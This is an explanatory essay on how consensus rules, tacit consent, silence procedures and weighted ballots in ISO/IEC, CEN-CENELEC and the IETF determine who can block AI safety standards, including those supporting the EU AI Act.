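# Consensus decision-making and veto power over AI safety standards

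## What consensus means and why AI standards depend on it

In consensus decision-making, a group adopts a text when its members generally agree and no important part of the group keeps objecting. The text does not need everyone's vote. Many conferences of states work this way, as do the committees that write technical standards. Such committees write most standards for artificial intelligence (AI), including the European ones that will show companies how an AI hiring tool or medical device can meet the law.

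Consensus looks like a strange way to set safety rules, because participants disagree about how dangerous AI systems are, which tests would reveal the danger and who should pay for them. Some participants also work for the companies that would have to run the tests. If any participant can block a text just by refusing to drop an objection, one would expect very weak standards or none.

Standards bodies still have reasons to use consensus. *Consensus in Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2024) explains that voting invites gaming and politics, whereas a result that everyone can live with is more likely to reflect a range of views. US federal purchasing policy, EU Regulation 1025/2012 (the EU's law on standardisation) and World Trade Organization recommendations also favour consensus, so a body that moved to plain majority voting could lose customers and legal standing. Consensus is even part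 of the definition of a standard. HZN's *Standard*, a glossary entry from the Croatian standards body, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body".

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Standards bodies rely on the definition of consensus in Guide 2, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish together. The current edition is ISO/IEC (2004), which they confirmed again in February 2026. The IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia, reproduces the definition in its entry *consensus* (2013).

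Consensus in this sense is "general agreement" that meets two conditions. No "important part of the concerned interests" may be in "sustained opposition to substantial issues", and the group must have tried to take into account "the views of all parties concerned" and to reconcile conflicting arguments. According to a short note after the definition, "Consensus need not imply unanimity."

Nearly every phrase of this has to be interpreted by somebody. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the two organizations' procedural rulebook, gives that job to the committee's leadership, which in practice means the chair, in consultation with the committee manager.

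Under the Directives, opposition counts as "sustained" only if someone voices it at a meeting that keeps minutes, an important part of the concerned interests maintains it, and it is incompatible with the committee's consensus. A complaint made outside the meeting doesn't count, nor does an objection raised once and then dropped. The third condition is a little circular, because consensus is itself the absence of sustained opposition. A chair can avoid the circularity by forming a provisional view of where the committee is heading and then asking whether the objection conflicts with it.

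The clause that explains the definition contains no test for "substantial issues". A chair can easily see that whether to require a safety test is a substantial issue and how to number the annexes is not. But when delegates dispute a single verb, one can see the change as copy-editing while another sees it as removing a safety duty. The chair then has to decide what the dispute is about before deciding whether it is substantial.

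The phrase "important part of the concerned interests" is the most open to interpretation. Developers, hospitals, consumers and trade unions all have interests in an AI standard, and one country's delegation may contain several of them, so an interest is different from a vote or a seat. ISO/IEC tell the leadership to determine the concerned interests case by case, but don't specify whether importance means market share, expertise, number of people or exposure to harm. The phrase also departs from older usage. ISO (1976) defined a standard by the "consensus or general approval of all interests affected by it", which, read literally, is much closer to unanimity.

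Whether one person can prevent consensus depends on how a standards body defines it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, has rules, quoted by Nottingham, that require no sustained objection "from anybody in the set". One person can therefore prevent consensus, although the chair may record the dissent and move on. In an ISO/IEC committee, the chair can find that consensus exists despite one person's objection if the chair judges that the person doesn't represent an important enough interest.

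A committee can reach consensus without hearing from people its standard affects. Job applicants rejected by a hiring system, for example, have an interest in how developers test it. But opposition counts only if someone raises it at a meeting, so if nobody attends on the applicants' behalf, their interest cannot prevent consensus, however important it is.

The condition about process is a duty to try. ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto": the leadership must make a good-faith attempt to resolve it, but it need not succeed. It may register the objection and continue the work, and the objector may appeal. (When national bodies later cast formal votes on a draft, numerical thresholds apply and the notion of sustained opposition drops out.)

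Under the formal rules, members of an ISO/IEC committee have a right to be heard but no individual right to stop the text, and the chair has a good deal of discretion. Committees may not work this way in practice. Nottingham lists, among the common failures of consensus, groups that set the bar so high that they require unanimity, which lets one stubborn participant hold up everyone else.

### Four rules in a committee of five

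People often confuse consensus with other decision rules, and a small example helps to separate them. Suppose five members must decide whether a draft standard should require outside testers to examine an AI system before its developer sells it. All five vote yes or no.

Under majority rule, more than half must approve, so three of the five votes carry the clause. A supermajority rule sets a higher share. If that share is two-thirds, the clause needs four votes, because two-thirds of five is a little over three. Under a unanimity rule, it needs all five.

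Each of these rules also sets a blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a decision by opposing it. If a committee has *n* members and a proposal needs *q* votes, the blocking minority is *n* − *q* + 1. When that number is one, every member has a veto, the ability to stop a decision alone.

| Rule | Votes needed out of five | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 | 3 |
| Two-thirds supermajority | 4 | 2 |
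| Unanimity | 5 | 1 (each member has a veto) |
| Consensus under Guide 2 | No fixed number | Depends on who objects, to what, and how the chair judges it |

Now suppose four members support the clause and one opposes it. It passes under majority rule and under the two-thirds rule, and it fails under unanimity. Whether it has consensus also depends on whom the objector represents. If the objector is one of three developers on the committee and the other two accept the clause, the chair might reasonably record the objection and carry on. But if the objector is the only member who speaks for the hospitals that would buy the system, the objection may well come from an important part of the concerned interests.

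With three in favour and two against, the clause passes under majority rule, but a chair would struggle to call this general agreement. Under Internet Engineering Task Force guidance, which Nottingham quotes, 51% of a working group falls short of even "rough" consensus, and 99% is better than rough. The guidance sets no threshold between the two.

What a member gains by blocking a standard depends on the fallback outcome, which is what happens if the committee reaches no agreement. There may be no standard, the old standard may stay in place, or a regulator may write its own rule. If the fallback is no standard, a developer who prefers that to a testing requirement loses nothing by holding out. If the same developer expects a regulator to impose a stricter test, holding out becomes a bad idea. Two committees with the same rules and members could therefore produce quite different texts if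 their fallback outcomes differ.

### How a voluntary text gains legal force

A technical standard provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, such as the dimensions of a plug or the steps a company should take to look for risks in an AI system. By default, the law doesn't require companies to follow a standard, though buyers may demand it in contracts.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems that could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These requirements cover areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and mostly prescribe results and processes without engineering detail. That detail comes from harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law.

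*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how a standard is made to support EU law. The Commission sends a request that names the legal provisions the standard should support. Experts in a European technical committee write a draft, with an annex that matches its clauses to those provisions, and independent consultants check the match. National bodies, which each represent one country, comment and vote on the draft at the Enquiry stage, then decide on the finished text in the Formal Vote. After publication, the Commission reviews the standard again and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal of the European Union.

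The legal effect comes from that citation. If a firm follows a cited standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who would have to disprove conformity. The first AI Act standard to be cited was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the presumption covers only the quality management duties in Article 17 of the Act. A firm still has to show by other means that its system is accurate or robust.

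Harmonised standards remain optional, as *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the Act's robustness requirements, also notes. But Bisconti and Galisai point out that without standards every provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and every assessor would have to evaluate evidence that is hard to compare across cases. This is part of the fallback outcome if a European committee cannot agree, because firms must still meet their legal duties without an agreed method. Legislators can postpone these duties, as they did in 2026 for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) recounts. The Commission has since proposed letting firms use some interim results of the drafting work before a standard is complete, as Prompt Media reported in *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026).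 If that became law, an unfinished text could also have legal value, which would change the fallback outcome again.

Single words therefore matter. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If the verb in a clause on testing a system against deliberate attacks is *shall*, a provider that skips the test has not followed the standard. If the committee changes the verb to *should*, the provider can skip the test and still claim to have followed the standard. This change is a tempting way to satisfy an objector because the document still covers testing but no longer requires it. But a committee cannot do this to every requirement. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, warns that documents with only guidance and recommendations cannot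 support a presumption of conformity.

A standard's error limits and the risks it covers can also weaken safety, as its verbs can. A general AI standard can hardly set one acceptable error rate for every use because, as Bisconti and Galisai note, a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. The committee therefore has to decide how firmly to bind providers when they choose and justify their own limits. It also has to decide whose risks the standard addresses. The Joint Research Centre found that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act addresses harm to individuals. Copying an international text that people already agree on would be the easy way to reach consensus, but it could miss the purpose of the law.

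### The bodies that use the rule

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the international committee for AI standards. According to ISO, it was created in 2017 and its secretariat is the American National Standards Institute. Organisations such as Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation take part as liaisons, without a vote.

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is its European counterpart and drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs the secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that over 1,000 experts contribute. They join through their national bodies.

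The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's basic technical standards. It has no formal membership, so it cannot determine who is entitled to vote. Instead, the chair of each working group judges whether there is rough consensus, sometimes after asking participants to hum.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and it has been the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. Its member states also decide by consensus, but in a stricter sense, because in practice a single state's objection can block a decision.

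"Consensus" thus covers quite different powers, and it is still unclear who can block a text in each of these bodies once the written rules and the fallback outcome are considered together. It is also unclear who speaks up. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) lists 34 resolutions from the October 2024 meeting under the line "Unless otherwise noted, resolutions were passed unanimously". That could mean that all the delegates agreed, or that some had doubts and kept them to themselves. Outsiders have trouble telling the difference in Europe as well, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Nor is it clear whose preferences prevail, since a text that nobody keeps opposing might be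 the one most members wanted, or the most that the least willing member would accept.

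## How silence becomes a decision

Committees that work by consensus often settle an item without a vote. When the discussion winds down, somebody sums it up, and if no one openly objects, the chair moves on. A decision made this way is a tacit agreement.

### From discussion to decision

The French sociologist Philippe Urfalino calls this way of deciding the rule of non-opposition, in a 2014 article of the same name. He breaks it into steps in an interview with Stéphanie Novak, *Comment s’arrêtent les décisions collectives ?*. A group discusses a question until a member, usually someone with authority such as the chair, speaks a little more formally and proposes what seems to be the result of the discussion. If a few people approve and the rest keep quiet, the proposal becomes the decision. If anyone objects, even very discreetly, the proposal fails and the discussion resumes until somebody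 makes another. If every proposal meets an objection, the group has no decision and has to meet again.

Suppose a committee has spent an hour debating whether developers must let outsiders test an AI system before its release. Some delegates want this requirement, and others want no clause at all. The chair says, "I think we agree that developers should consider an outside test. Any objections?" Two delegates nod and the others look at their screens. No one objects, so the committee adopts the clause, without knowing how many delegates prefer it to a requirement or to no clause.

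Real meetings can look much like this. Pritzlaff-Scheele (2017), in *Between “Apparent Unanimity” and Majority Vote*, analysed film of political committees and a university faculty board in Germany. In one committee, one member wanted to pass a new problem to a local committee, while another wanted the committee itself to act. About seven minutes into the discussion, a third member suggested doing both. People liked the idea, but they spent another 22 minutes on small variations, such as whether to write an official letter or make phone calls. Then the chair said "I take it we all agree on that", and nobody disagreed. Pritzlaff-Scheele suspects that after several members had endorsed one version or another, the others would have found it hard to object.

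The faculty board was arguing over whether an agreement should oblige new professors to teach at a graduate school. The chair didn't want the agreement to be that specific. When he put it to a vote, he asked for votes against and then for abstentions, saw none, and declared that it had passed unanimously. He never asked who was in favour. The board used this method very often, and someone who read only "passed unanimously" in its minutes could not tell whether the members had voted in favour or just stayed silent.

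### Consent and approval

A unanimity rule requires every member to approve, while a non-opposition rule requires members only to consent, which Urfalino treats as a much looser requirement. If three members of a five-person committee say yes and two say nothing, the proposal fails under unanimity, because two approvals are missing, but passes under non-opposition. In *Knowing and Navigating Decision Rules*, Mendiguren likewise distinguishes between requiring everyone to affirm a proposal and requiring only that no one actively object.

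A silent member may agree and see no need to say so. According to Urfalino, the member may also agree with reservations, not know what to do, defer to people who know more, or be opposed but lack an argument that the group would accept as valid. Some groups offer a way to distinguish a few of these cases. *Consensual decision-making* (Polletta, 2011) describes processes in which a participant can "stand aside", which means disagreeing openly without blocking the proposal.

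Researchers were slow to recognise this as a decision rule. The first description Urfalino found was by two political scientists, Jürg Steiner and Robert Dorff, who followed a party in a Swiss canton for a year. About a third of some 200 decisions didn't fit any of the methods they had listed beforehand. People can also use the rule without recognising it. Members of the French commission that authorised medicines did so from 1978 until about 2000, thinking they were deciding by unanimity.

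The looseness lets a group act without sorting its members into winners and losers. Urfalino also found that some experts on the medicines commission were glad to have less influence over drugs outside their specialty. The drawback is that the group can make a decision without anyone knowing how many members prefer each option, and even people who think they know are guessing.

### The power to word the proposal

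In many votes, the options compete with each other. Urfalino points out that under non-opposition they come one at a time, and the first one that nobody contests becomes the decision. This gives an advantage to whoever words the proposal. If no delegate would object to either "developers should test" or "developers should consider testing", the committee adopts whichever one the chair reads out first, and may never compare the two.

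The wording of the question also affects who speaks up. In the guidance document *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282), Resnick (2014) explains that a chair who asks "Is everyone OK with choice A?" will hear from people who would simply prefer something else, while "Can anyone not live with choice A?" will mostly draw answers from people who think A is unworkable. Resnick recommends the second question, followed by a request for reasons, because it separates serious problems from matters of taste. It also means that people need a stronger objection before they speak, which helps whoever chose A.

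In groups without a chair, someone tends to take on the role. Pritzlaff-Scheele also ran 50 experimental groups, usually of five people, with 210 participants in all. Each group had eight minutes to agree on three questions about regulating financial markets, and the participants had conflicting roles and earned extra pay for results that suited them. Each group had one decision form and one pen. The person who took the pen usually also summed up the discussion and pressed the group to agree. The experiment shows how the role arises, but she doesn't report whether the people who took it got more of what they wanted.

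The instructions required unanimous decisions, but 62% of the groups openly switched to majority voting on at least one of the three questions and still presented the whole result as unanimous. Time pressure explains some of this, and the participants had no future meetings to worry about, unlike members of a standing committee. Pritzlaff-Scheele concludes that real committees also contain minorities who keep quiet when the chair declares agreement. That is plausible, but her films can't confirm it because they don't show what members privately preferred.

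The person who writes the summary has limited influence, because somebody will usually protest if it is badly wrong. But the summary will stand if nobody minds it enough to object, so its author has more influence when objecting is harder.

### The price of objecting

Much of the research on consensus assumes that any member can veto a proposal just by expressing disagreement. Krick (2017), in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, argues that this is usually wrong. In the procedure she calls tacit consent, the chair performs a "confirmation act", such as announcing that the group seems to have reached consensus, only after a long discussion has run out of new arguments. By then the group expects members to have raised anything vital. Someone who objects at this stage without a new argument disrupts work that the others thought they had finished, and is likely to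 be treated with contempt.

The burden therefore falls on the objector in two ways. Objectors have to speak up, usually in front of people whose cooperation they will need at the next meeting, while supporters can get the text adopted by doing nothing. The group also has to accept the objection as valid. One chair may treat frowning and muttering as dissent, while another counts only a well-argued case. A committee of experts will want reasons beyond dislike of the text.

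Some members can object more easily than others. Krick cites Claus-Dieter Ehlermann and Lothar Ehring, who argue that a country opposing a World Trade Organization (WTO) decision alone comes under pressure that only large, robust members can withstand for long. In expert groups, people who argue quickly and confidently have the advantage.

Krick's strongest claim is that a lone opponent cannot block a decision in a group that can vote if consensus fails, because the majority will outvote them. In June 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, opposed the European Council's candidate for president of the European Commission and threatened both to call a vote and to veto the choice. The leaders decided by qualified majority, only Hungary's Viktor Orbán sided with Cameron, and the candidate was approved. But the claim holds only where a vote is a real possibility. Krick notes that WTO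 rules provide for voting but members never use it, so a member can still veto a decision there, at least if it can sustain its opposition.

Her conclusion also depends partly on how she defines a veto. She reserves the word for dissent at the end, when a joint decision is already taking shape, and treats earlier objections as a normal part of discussion. A delegate who gets a testing duty deleted from the first draft hasn't used a veto in this sense, even though the duty is gone and the delegate gave up less to remove it than a late objector would have. So Krick gives good reasons to expect few last-minute vetoes, but not to think that individual members have little power to remove things they dislike.

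### An illustration with ten members

The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate how the burden of objecting affects the result. Ten members consider a text, and a single objection stops it. Let *L* be what a member loses if the text passes, and *c* what that member loses by objecting, in time, goodwill and reputation. A member objects only if *L* > *c*. Suppose *c* = 4 for everyone.

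First, suppose that six members would each lose 3 if the text passed, and the other four members want it. Each of the six would lose 4 by objecting, so they all stay silent (each may also be waiting for another to object), and the text passes. In a vote, it would have failed by six to four.

Now suppose nine members want the text and one would lose 5. Since 5 is more than 4, that member objects and the text fails. In a vote it would have passed by nine to one.

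Each text passes if no member's loss exceeds *c*, however many members oppose it, so a single loss of 5 blocks a text while six moderate losses totaling 18 do not. If the committee lowered *c* to 2, perhaps by letting members object anonymously, the six would object and the first text would fail as well.

The inequality that Krick describes arises because objecting harms some participants more than others. If objecting does a large company 1 unit of harm, the company will block a text that would do it 2 units of harm. If objecting does a small charity 6 units of harm, because it needs the others' goodwill, the charity will accept a text that would do it 5.

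An objection may also fail to stop the text. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the member objects only if *pL* > *c*. With *L* = 5 and *c* = 4, *p* must be above 0.8. When the group can easily vote instead, *p* for a lone opponent is close to zero, and the model predicts silence. Cameron objected anyway. Krick's explanation is that an open "no" can be useful even when it fails, because it shows voters at home where a politician stands. For such a member, *c* may be negative because objecting brings a benefit.

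### Silence with a deadline

Organisations can also do all this in writing. Under a silence procedure, the chair circulates a text with a deadline, and the text is adopted unless a member objects in time. Surf Wiki's *Silence procedure* reproduces the rules of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of European, Central Asian and North American states. The chair proposes the procedure at a meeting and states exactly when the silence will expire. Any state can refuse on the spot. Otherwise the secretariat issues an interim text, and a state can "break the silence" by writing to the chair before the deadline. Proposing an amendment also breaks the silence, so a state can't ask for even a small change without stopping the adoption. If no state writes, the chair informs them all that the decision has passed, and they may still attach formal reservations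 and statements of how they interpret it.

Members mostly use such procedures for routine texts or texts they have already negotiated. The Council of the European Union uses one for certain appointments and some foreign policy decisions. Open-source software projects have a looser version called lazy consensus, which the Apache Software Foundation sums up as "silence is consent". MEDLab's *Lazy consensus* describes how a contributor announces a plan and goes ahead unless somebody objects.

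Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, members of the United Nations General Assembly could not gather to vote. In decision 74/544 they allowed their president to circulate drafts under a silence procedure of at least 72 hours, after which a draft passed if no member had objected. The Assembly adopted resolution 74/270, a call for global solidarity against the disease, this way on 2 April 2020. Within days of that adoption, a rival Russian draft, which also criticised unilateral sanctions, failed because Ukraine, the United States and others objected. In an ordinary session Russia could have asked for a vote. Without that option, any one of the 193 members could block any draft, whereas Cameron could not block a decision alone in 2014.

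A silence procedure favours adoption only because someone chose adoption as the default. In WTO trade disputes, members adopt a panel's report unless there is a consensus against adopting it, a rule Mendiguren calls reverse consensus. A country that has won its case can therefore prevent the report's rejection alone by declining to join that consensus, whereas under ordinary consensus a single member can prevent adoption.

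### Rough consensus

The IETF tries to prevent either a quiet majority or a stubborn individual from deciding the outcome. Resnick advises chairs to consider the objections themselves, not how many people raise them. His guidance describes principles and doesn't change the IETF's formal rules. A working group has rough consensus once it has addressed every objection, even if the objectors aren't satisfied. Addressing an objection means seriously considering the problem and either fixing it or deciding, for a reason the group can state, that it isn't bad enough to stop the work.

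In one of Resnick's two extreme examples, more than a hundred people are working on a protocol, and a few of them warn that it will congest the network and has no mechanism for backing off when that happens. Nobody answers them, and a hundred participants then write in to say that the document is ready. There is still not even rough consensus, because the problem remains open.

In the other example, half a dozen experts do all the work. One of them wants to replace a well-known algorithm with a more elegant one that suits his or her company's hardware. The others reply that the existing algorithm is well understood and widely used, and that it works acceptably on that hardware too. The expert then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to write in support of the change. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. The chair may then declare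 consensus for the original text, though that consensus is "rough in the extreme".

In Urfalino's account of non-opposition, opponents who stay silent let the text through, but in Resnick's first example supporters have to speak, because an unanswered objection stops the text. The duty to answer continues even if the objector has left or lost interest. When a minority still sees a serious flaw but says, in effect, "Forget it, do what you want", Resnick calls this capitulation, though most committees would take it as agreement. He says the chair must still get an answer to the technical problem. He also rejects deals in which two sides each drop a sound objection to the other's proposal, since the document then contains two flaws.

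In our ten-member illustration, this would help the six silent members only if someone had mentioned their problem at least once, even if they then dropped it, because a chair can't follow up on an objection that nobody raised.

For the same reason, Resnick is wary of polls, including the IETF's custom of humming for or against a proposal. A hum at the start of a discussion can show the chair where to begin, but a hum at the end may discourage a minority from speaking. The wording and order of the questions can also change the result. He thinks a chair who already senses agreement should say so and ask for remaining concerns.

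### Who decides whether an objection is sound

Rough consensus removes one kind of veto, because a person can't hold up the work by repeating an objection the group has already answered. But the chair decides whether the group has answered it. Jim Reid (2011) made this point in *defining consensus*, a post to a mailing list of RIPE, a European forum for internet operators that also works by consensus. He wrote that nobody there can have a veto, and that consensus in a working group "is whatever its chairs decide is consensus".

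So the power to block moves, at least in part, from the members to the chair, who can keep a text open against the wishes of a hundred people if they agree with a lone objector, or put the objection aside if they don't. Resnick does limit this power. The chair should consult the group's charter and requirements, or outside experts, and must explain to objectors why the group won't accommodate them. The chair may not rely on a crowd that merely calls the objection invalid. An objector can also appeal, but Resnick admits that his second example would be about the hardest call a chair could face, and incredibly difficult for an appeals body to sort out.

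The method works best when people can check an objection. Engineers can test whether a protocol congests a network, and an AI standards committee could check a claim that a proposed test misses a known kind of attack. But suppose a patients' group says that a 2% error rate is too high for a diagnostic system, and the developers reply that a lower limit would keep useful products off the market. Both sides may have the facts right, and the chair has no technical way to settle how much risk patients should bear. If the chair finds that the committee has addressed the objection, this may only mean that most members heard it and preferred the developers' answer. Outsiders have no vote count to check.

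## Who can block a standard under the written rules

The IETF has no fallback vote. In ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC committees, a chair also judges consensus during drafting, but national bodies then vote on the draft under fixed thresholds. An objector can therefore stop a text either by convincing the chair during drafting or by finding enough national bodies to vote against it.

SC 42, the international AI committee, used to follow the general ISO/IEC Directives and a supplement for its parent committee, JTC 1. In a letter of 1 May, ISO (2026) announced that a single edition would replace both from 5 October 2026, so the committee now works under the same rules as any other ISO or IEC committee.

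### Drafting in ISO/IEC

National bodies choose how much to take part in each committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote on formal questions and contribute to meetings. An observing member may read and comment on drafts and attend meetings.

Opponents can stop a standard before anyone drafts it. A new project needs the approval of two-thirds of the participating members voting. Some of the members that approve it must also offer experts, at least four of them in a committee of up to 16 participating members and at least five in a larger one. A proposal for a standard on testing AI systems for deceptive behaviour, for example, could fail with no votes against it if too few countries offered experts to write it. The proposer can ask for four more weeks to find them. ISO/IEC does not count a no vote unless the member gives a reason, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge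 whether the reason is good.

If the proposal passes, a working group writes the draft. National bodies appoint most of its experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity, so one appointed by the German body can object to something that Germany supports. The group works by consensus and continues until it agrees on a text. The Directives don't separately explain how its convenor should recognise agreement. They do count minuted working group meetings as a place to voice sustained opposition, so an expert who objects there has met one of the conditions for it.

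The committee then sends the text to its members for comment, normally for eight weeks, and must respond to every comment. If the secretariat proposes to move on, it takes two participating members who disagree to make the committee discuss the draft at a meeting, and they can't force a change to it.

The chair then judges whether the participating members have reached consensus, under clause 2.5.7 of the current Directives (2.5.6 in older editions), and can proceed despite unresolved sustained opposition. If consensus on a revised draft is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the participating members may be enough to send it forward. With 30 members voting, 11 votes against would prevent a two-thirds majority, but the chair might not call a vote.

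So it matters who chooses the chair. A subcommittee's secretariat nominates the chair, and two-thirds of the parent committee's participating members who vote must approve. For SC 42, the American National Standards Institute nominates and the members of JTC 1 approve. The chair may not represent a country and has no vote, but has another power over objections. Once the convenor or project leader has confirmed that the working group's experts agree, the chair can skip the committee stage, and national bodies without an expert in the group then lose a round of comments. ISO and IEC advise against skipping the stage if doing so could compromise consensus.

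A small group may also be able to stop a project by slowing it down. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the final ballot (the approval stage) within 36 months, and they allow only one extension of up to 12 months. Opponents can use up much of that time by repeatedly raising points that the committee has to answer. The main protection against this is the chair's power to decide that consensus exists despite their objections.

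The committee can use a four-week silence procedure for questions that nobody expects to be controversial. A single participating member can stop adoption under this procedure, but its objection only forces a vote on the question.

### The 30-vote ballot

When the chair sends a draft to the enquiry ballot, every national body may vote, including those that take no part in the committee. They have 12 weeks. If the draft needs a final ballot, they have another six. In both ballots the draft must pass two tests:

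- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour.
- No more than one-quarter of all votes cast are negative.

Suppose 30 national bodies vote, all of them participating members. One-quarter of 30 is 7.5, so it takes eight negative votes to block the draft, and no single country can veto it.

The two-thirds test alone would allow ten negatives, so it can decide the result only when countries outside the participating membership vote too. If 20 of the 30 votes come from participating members and seven of those 20 vote no, the draft fails with only 65% of them in favour, even though seven is less than a quarter of 30. But eight of the ten countries that took no part in the work can also block a draft that all 20 participating members support, because eight is more than a quarter of 30.

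ISO/IEC do not count abstentions or negative votes without technical comments. Either exclusion can change the result, as these examples with 30 participating members show.

| In favour | Against | Abstaining | Votes counted | Negative share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 7 | 0 | 30 | 23.3% | Passes |
| 22 | 8 | 0 | 30 | 26.7% | Fails |
| 22 | 8, one without technical comments | 0 | 29 | 24.1% | Passes |
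| 21 | 7 | 2 | 28 | 25.0% | Passes |
| 20 | 7 | 3 | 27 | 25.9% | Fails |

Abstentions can thus make a draft easier to block. If three supporters abstain, seven opponents are enough. ISO and IEC encourage a national body to abstain when its own experts and companies can't agree, or when it has no expert input. Several countries might be in that position on a contested AI safety clause.

The requirement to support a negative vote with technical comments could also matter more for AI standards than for standards on screws, because a country might vote against an AI standard that it thinks leaves patients with too much risk. If the committee manager finds that the comments are not clearly technical, the manager must contact the national body within two weeks. If the two can't agree, the technical management board, which oversees the committees, takes up the matter. An objector would do better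 to ask for a particular error limit or test than to complain that the text is unsafe.

A national body may not make its yes vote conditional on a change to the draft. If it would accept the draft with one amendment, it must either vote no with comments, which might block the draft, or vote yes and hope the committee makes the change anyway. At the final ballot, it can no longer hope for a technical change, because ISO/IEC allow none once the final draft is approved and keep the comments for the next review.

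### After a failed ballot

Blocking a draft doesn't necessarily end the project. After a failed enquiry ballot, the chair, in consultation with the other officers, can send a revised draft to a new eight-week vote, return it to the committee for comments or turn it into a technical specification. Cancelling the project requires a committee decision. After a failed final ballot, the committee itself chooses among similar options.

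A technical specification is a document for subjects that are still developing or on which a full standard has failed. It can contain requirements, as can a publicly available specification, which a committee uses when the market urgently needs something. Both are easier to pass:

| Decision | Rule | Negatives that block, out of 30 participating members |
|---|---|---|
| New project | Two-thirds in favour | 11 |
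| International Standard | Two-thirds in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes negative | 8 |
| Technical specification | Two-thirds in favour | 11 |
| Publicly available specification | Simple majority | 15 |

Eight, nine or ten opponents can therefore prevent a text from becoming an International Standard, but they can't prevent the committee from publishing the same text as a technical specification. Denying the text the status of an International Standard may be all the opponents wanted, but it may achieve very little if companies follow the specification anyway.

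The losing side can appeal within eight weeks of a decision. An appeal against SC 42 goes to JTC 1, then to the technical management board and finally to the council board. A participating member may argue that the committee broke the rules, or that its action or inaction is not in the best interests of international trade or of public factors such as safety, health or the environment. A country could in principle use the safety ground against a committee that removed an important test. But an appeal about a draft is admissible only if it involves a question of principle or if the draft's contents could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC, so an objection that a threshold should be stricter probably wouldn't qualify.

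An appeal also does not stop the drafting. Work continues up to and including the approval stage, so an appeal can delay only publication.

### Weighted votes in CEN and CENELEC

The European rules resemble the international ones but set a lower voting threshold. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a working group of individual experts writes the draft, and the committee's chair must first try to get unanimous agreement, then consensus. If that fails and there is doubt, a majority of the national bodies in the committee can decide, whereas the ISO/IEC rules require two-thirds. The committee has to record any sustained opposition, but the draft still goes forward to the Enquiry.

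The Enquiry normally lasts 12 weeks. If the national bodies approve the draft and the committee accepts no technical changes, it can skip the Formal Vote and publish. If they reject the draft, the committee may revise the text and still put it to the Formal Vote, or hold a second Enquiry. A lost Enquiry vote is therefore a warning. The Formal Vote lasts eight weeks, and a negative result leaves the Technical Board, in which each national body has one delegate, to decide what to do next. CEN-CENELEC require a reason for every negative vote but, in contrast to ISO/IEC, exclude only abstentions when they count. (In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional procedure for some delayed AI Act standards. These are the normal rules.)

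CEN and CENELEC weight votes differently:

- **CEN:** at least 55% of the votes cast must be in favour, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted.
- **CENELEC:** a simple majority of the votes cast must be in favour, and so must at least 71% of the weighted votes. The weights run from 3 for Iceland and Malta to 29 for the largest countries.

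Votes on standards requested by the European Commission, including the harmonised standards for the AI Act, are counted twice: once for all 34 members and once for the "Blue-type" members, the 29 from the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Iceland and Norway). The draft passes if the Blue count succeeds, whatever the result of the full count. If only the full count succeeds, the Technical Board discusses the matter and, if it can't reach consensus, takes a weighted vote of the Blue members. The other five members (the UK, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia) can therefore vote on a requested standard but can't block one that the Blue members approve.

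In CEN's population table for 2026, the 29 Blue countries have about 456 million people, so opponents with just over 35% of them, or some 160 million, can stop a draft on the population test. Germany and France have 152 million between them, which isn't enough, but with Austria they reach 161 million. If those three vote against a draft and the other 26 vote in favour, the supporters have 64.7% of the population and the Blue count fails. If the five countries outside the Blue group also voted yes, the count of all members would succeed and the Technical Board would have to discuss the draft. Its final vote would again be a weighted vote of the Blue members, so the draft would still fail if nobody changed sides.

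Small countries can also block a standard, but it takes more of them. Reaching 55% requires at least 16 of the 29 votes, so 14 opponents are enough to block. The 14 smallest Blue countries have less than 10% of the population.

In CENELEC, the Blue members' weights add up to 333, and opponents need at least 97 to keep supporters below 71%. Germany, France and Austria together have 68, which is too few to block a standard. Germany, France and Italy have 87, so they would still need a fourth country with a weight of at least 10.

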